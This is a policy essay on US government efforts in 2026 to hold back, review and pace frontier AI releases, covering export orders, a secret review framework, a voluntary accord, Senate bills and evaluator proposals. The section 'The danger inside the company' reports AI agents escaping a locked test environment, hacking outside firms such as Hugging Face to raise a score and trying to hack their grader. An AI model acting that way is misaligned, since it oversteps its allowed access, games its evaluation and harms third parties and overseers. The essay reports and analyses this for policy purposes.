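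OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to the method. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and everyone else. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to Teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

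OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't assemble a complete one by itself. OpenAI had already run automated attempts to break the safeguards, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, an advanced AI chip. During the preview, outside testers kept trying to break the safeguards, and OpenAI checked how often the safeguards interrupted legitimate work.

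CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, the company announced that it would make GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

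OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the preview prevented a serious problem or led to a few small adjustments. Altman supported government testing if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and called the officials' technical abilities impressive (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*).

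| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Export order backed by penalties | Request from the White House |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before public release |
| Who had access | Nobody at first, then more than 100 American organizations for Mythos 5 | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |
| Known repair | New classifier against the reported bypass | "Many changes", none specified |
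| How it ended | Lutnick withdrew the order after Anthropic made commitments | OpenAI released the model after more government testing |

The White House's denial is hard to reconcile with what Altman told his staff. OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Anthropic lost its best models because of a letter. OpenAI could have refused, but it had good reason to expect a similar letter if it did. The denial also makes it hard for a company to appeal if it is refused permission, because officially no such permission exists.

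### How far the power reaches

Anthropic's models went offline within hours of Lutnick's letter, whereas the FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX after its second crash. The letter took effect so quickly because one American company controlled every copy of the models and its managers faced prosecution if they disobeyed. Neither condition depends on the model's capabilities, so the same method should work on a more capable one.

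Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it obeyed the order, and Bove points out that a long fight with the administration could have spoiled those plans. Its compliance therefore doesn't show that the order was lawful, and a company with less to lose might have challenged the order in court and won.

Developers also learned little about how to avoid the next hold. Anthropic had let officials test Fable 5 before the launch and, if the Reuters source is right, had received their approval. OpenAI had spent a month showing them GPT-5.6. Neither company could look up a score its model had to reach or a date by which officials had to decide. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish technical thresholds for all developers, using an existing category in export rules for new items. Without such a standard, a company's best protection is a good relationship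 with the officials in charge, which OpenAI can build more easily than a small competitor can. A rival could also gain by reporting a bypass, since officials might act before anyone checks how serious it is.

Eighteen days is also too short to show that the government could hold back a model for months. Customers had already begun to suffer, and the complaints from Congress came within a week. Spencer Fane notes that the suspension was longer than the brief outages for which software contracts usually offer credit, but perhaps too short to let a customer cancel. If it had lasted longer, more customers would have sued or moved to another supplier, and foreign customers would have had a particular reason to choose one outside American control.

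The letter could not have forced the withdrawal of Kimi K2.7, which matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, because Lutnick had no comparable power over the managers of its Chinese developer. The government might have a stronger legal case for stopping an American developer from publishing a model's weights, since export law applies more naturally to a file that leaves the country than to answers from a server. But it would have to act before publication, and the order against Anthropic came three days after release.

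## The search for lasting authority, July to December 2026

The holds on Anthropic and OpenAI followed no published procedure. A regular procedure was due by 1 August under the June executive order, and over the following months the White House, members of Congress and the AI companies proposed more durable arrangements. In July, a security incident at OpenAI persuaded many people in the industry that controlling releases might not be enough.

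### A framework nobody can read

The White House said it had finished its review framework on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that officials wouldn't describe the framework's contents but would discuss it with companies the next day. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House wouldn't disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

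Most of what outsiders know comes from the June order. Under it, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agencies could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments, and that the government publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. It accepts that an extra check would take time, which could be a problem in a 30-day review.

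*オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site クラウド Watch, reports that the review excludes open-weight models and calls this a strange place to draw the line. It is strange because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. The exemption matters little while the best American open-weight models are about six months behind, but it would matter a great deal if one caught up.

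Conner calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice. He made the case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Officials now influence which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner concedes that no single step created a licence, but he argues that after the export order against Anthropic, every developer knows what might happen if it refuses a request.

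The White House maintains that it doesn't approve releases, and it repeated this to CNBC in July. CNBC's sources, however, said officials had begun dictating which organizations could use the newest models (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Conner's view is better supported in OpenAI's case, since Altman described customer-by-customer approval to his own staff. It would be a clearer test if a company refused a request and released its model anyway.

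Conner accepts the government having the power to hold back a model, but wants Congress to grant it temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Otherwise, he warns, an administration could give its own party early access to a model before an election but deny it to the other party, or favor a company in which the president's family had invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but the secrecy would make them hard to detect. Even before the export order, Heath (2026) had complained in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking.

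On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government offices under the Freedom of Information Act. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group wants the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the review.

The reasons for keeping the tests secret don't apply to the deadlines or the procedure for disputing a decision. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favors large companies, which have read the rules and can plan around them. The White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Being left out may not hurt them yet if their models are exempt, but they can't check the terms of the exemption.

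### The September accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it too. A board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

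The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", created no legal duties but mentions that laws might eventually make sense. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", whereas David Sacks welcomed it as the companies accepting responsibility. Trump said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll from that month in which 55 percent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

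The accord doesn't restrict when companies release models. An auditor can report that a company's controls are failing, but only the company can decide to hold back the model. On 3 December the signatories agreed with the administration's AI task force that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim to" have its board committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

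The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet all of its own deadlines and release several models before its auditor reported anything. The audits could still give Congress better evidence if it later writes a law.

### Three bills in Congress

One Senate bill would have required companies to give the government access to a model 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it. That period is only 19 days shorter than the 64-day lead that closed models had when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

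A second proposal came from Senators John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee overseeing the Commerce Department; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reuters described their draft in September, as *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) recounts. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would therefore provide a law written for the purpose and a right of appeal, both of which Lutnick's letter lacked. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests.

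The strictest proposal, the Ban Superintelligence Act, gained attention after Democrats won control of Congress in November. Its backers include Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders. The act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, a term its secretary would define and could redefine as the technology improved. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the secretary would also get complete access to the companies' digital and physical infrastructure. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

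This would restrict AI earlier than American law restricts drugs, since a company may begin drug trials after 30 days if the FDA doesn't object. The broad definition would let the department keep up with new methods without waiting for Congress. But it would also give one official the kind of discretion that critics dislike in the unpublished framework.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Length of review | If the reviewer does nothing | Latest known status |
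|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | NSA director picks the models, and officials help choose early users | Up to 30 days before partners get access | The company may go ahead, at least on paper | Finished in August, unpublished in mid-October |
| September accord | The company, advised by its auditor and board | None set | The company may go ahead | First deadlines on 31 December |
| 45-day Senate bill | Government gets access to the model | 45 days before release | Not settled | Blocked |
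| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | The government, subject to the courts | None reported | Probably the company may go ahead | No published text in mid-September |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Secretary of a new department | None reported | No permit, so no advanced work | Not passed, and uncertain of moderate Democrats' support in November |

Any bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends in January 2027 expires, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto a permit law, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

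### The danger inside the company

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the internet. To score higher on a cybersecurity test, they hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

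Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

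A hold on release would not have prevented the escape, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing. Such holds also let a company use a finished model itself. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. The June order's 30 days end when outside partners get the model, so the order does not limit use by the developer's own staff.

Internal use matters more as AI takes over AI research. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. If a new model made a company's researchers one and a half times as productive, then during a three-month hold they would do work that would take four and a half months at their old pace, while everyone outside waited for the model. The company might work faster than it would have without the hold, because it could use chips for research instead of serving customers. It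 would also lose revenue, so the hold could speed up or slow down its research overall. A government that wants more time to prepare for the next model therefore can't rely on delaying the release of this one.

### Asking for a brake

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the U.S. government to back international work on technology and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI research.

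The signatories ask for the ability to slow down but leave open when to use it, which is a more modest request than the 2023 letter's six-month pause. They are also much more directly involved in AI development than the 2023 signatories, and include Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Like the biologists of 1974, they could slow the research themselves, but unlike the biologists, they didn't promise to stop anything. They explained that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

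Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but each fears losing customers and influence if it slows down alone. A promise to slow down if rivals do would solve this only if each company could check what the others were doing.

### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei proposed a way to start. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He says this pacing wouldn't mean halting training.

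First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. This would cover internal work, which a hold on releases does not. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, although it would be difficult to verify.

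In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to companies designing their own regulation. He argues that every step would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise its plan whenever it became inconvenient. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

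The fines matter because they can make it unprofitable for a company to break its promises. If a company could gain $1 billion by breaking a promise and evaluators had a 50 percent chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to deter the company. Better evaluators raise the chance of detection, but under a voluntary scheme the penalty is mostly embarrassment and perhaps some lost business.

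Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth of that would be tempted to apply for a job at the company they were checking, but matching the salary might mean relying on money from people invested in the company's success. He expects that without government enforcement, embedded evaluators would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

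Amodei wants governments to make the first step compulsory, which would deal with enforcement but not with the problem of companies paying their own evaluators. A public agency could collect a fee from each company and choose the evaluators itself, much as drug companies' fees pay for FDA reviewers. Government oversight wouldn't be free of the industry's influence either. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

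The second step may conflict with competition law, which can treat an agreement between rivals to delay their products as an illegal restriction on supply, even if they want to make the products safer. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The September accord avoids much of this difficulty because its signatories agreed to work on safety standards, not on how fast to develop or release models. A law that set the pace for everyone would also avoid the difficulty and address Karpf's complaint that the companies were choosing their own pace.

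### What would a limit measure?

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

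Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives the actual next word a typical probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. An agreement could require stronger safeguards before any company's model went below, say, 5. Such a threshold is attractive because a company can calculate perplexity without deciding which abilities are dangerous.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can make it much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text.

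This is a serious weakness, since Z.ai used that kind of practice to give GLM-5.3 its hacking skills. Tests of particular abilities would catch such a change, but testers have to keep making the tests harder and may overlook an ability. An agreement could use perplexity as an early warning and separate tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Even then, somebody outside the company would have to check the figures during training, so the proposal would still need Amodei's evaluators.

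### Rivals abroad

Any American limit leaves Chinese developers free to continue, and Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead. The fear is reasonable because the American lead is only a few months. If American companies stopped improving their models and Chinese companies kept their pace, the lead would disappear in about that time. If American companies only slowed down, the lead would shrink more gradually, or might not shrink at all if Chinese companies depend on learning from American models.

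The two governments have talked about AI without agreeing on a pace. In September they announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Within weeks Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

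An agreement on releases would be easier to verify than one on development. Anyone can test a model once a company puts it on sale or publishes its weights, so others would soon discover a forbidden release. Development inside a company leaves less evidence. To check it, each country might have to admit foreign evaluators to its most valuable laboratories, where they could also learn trade secrets.

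Britain wants to start with broader principles. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. It could include the countries that matter most, since the United States and China are both in the G20. But it wouldn't limit the pace of development, which governments would still have to negotiate separately.
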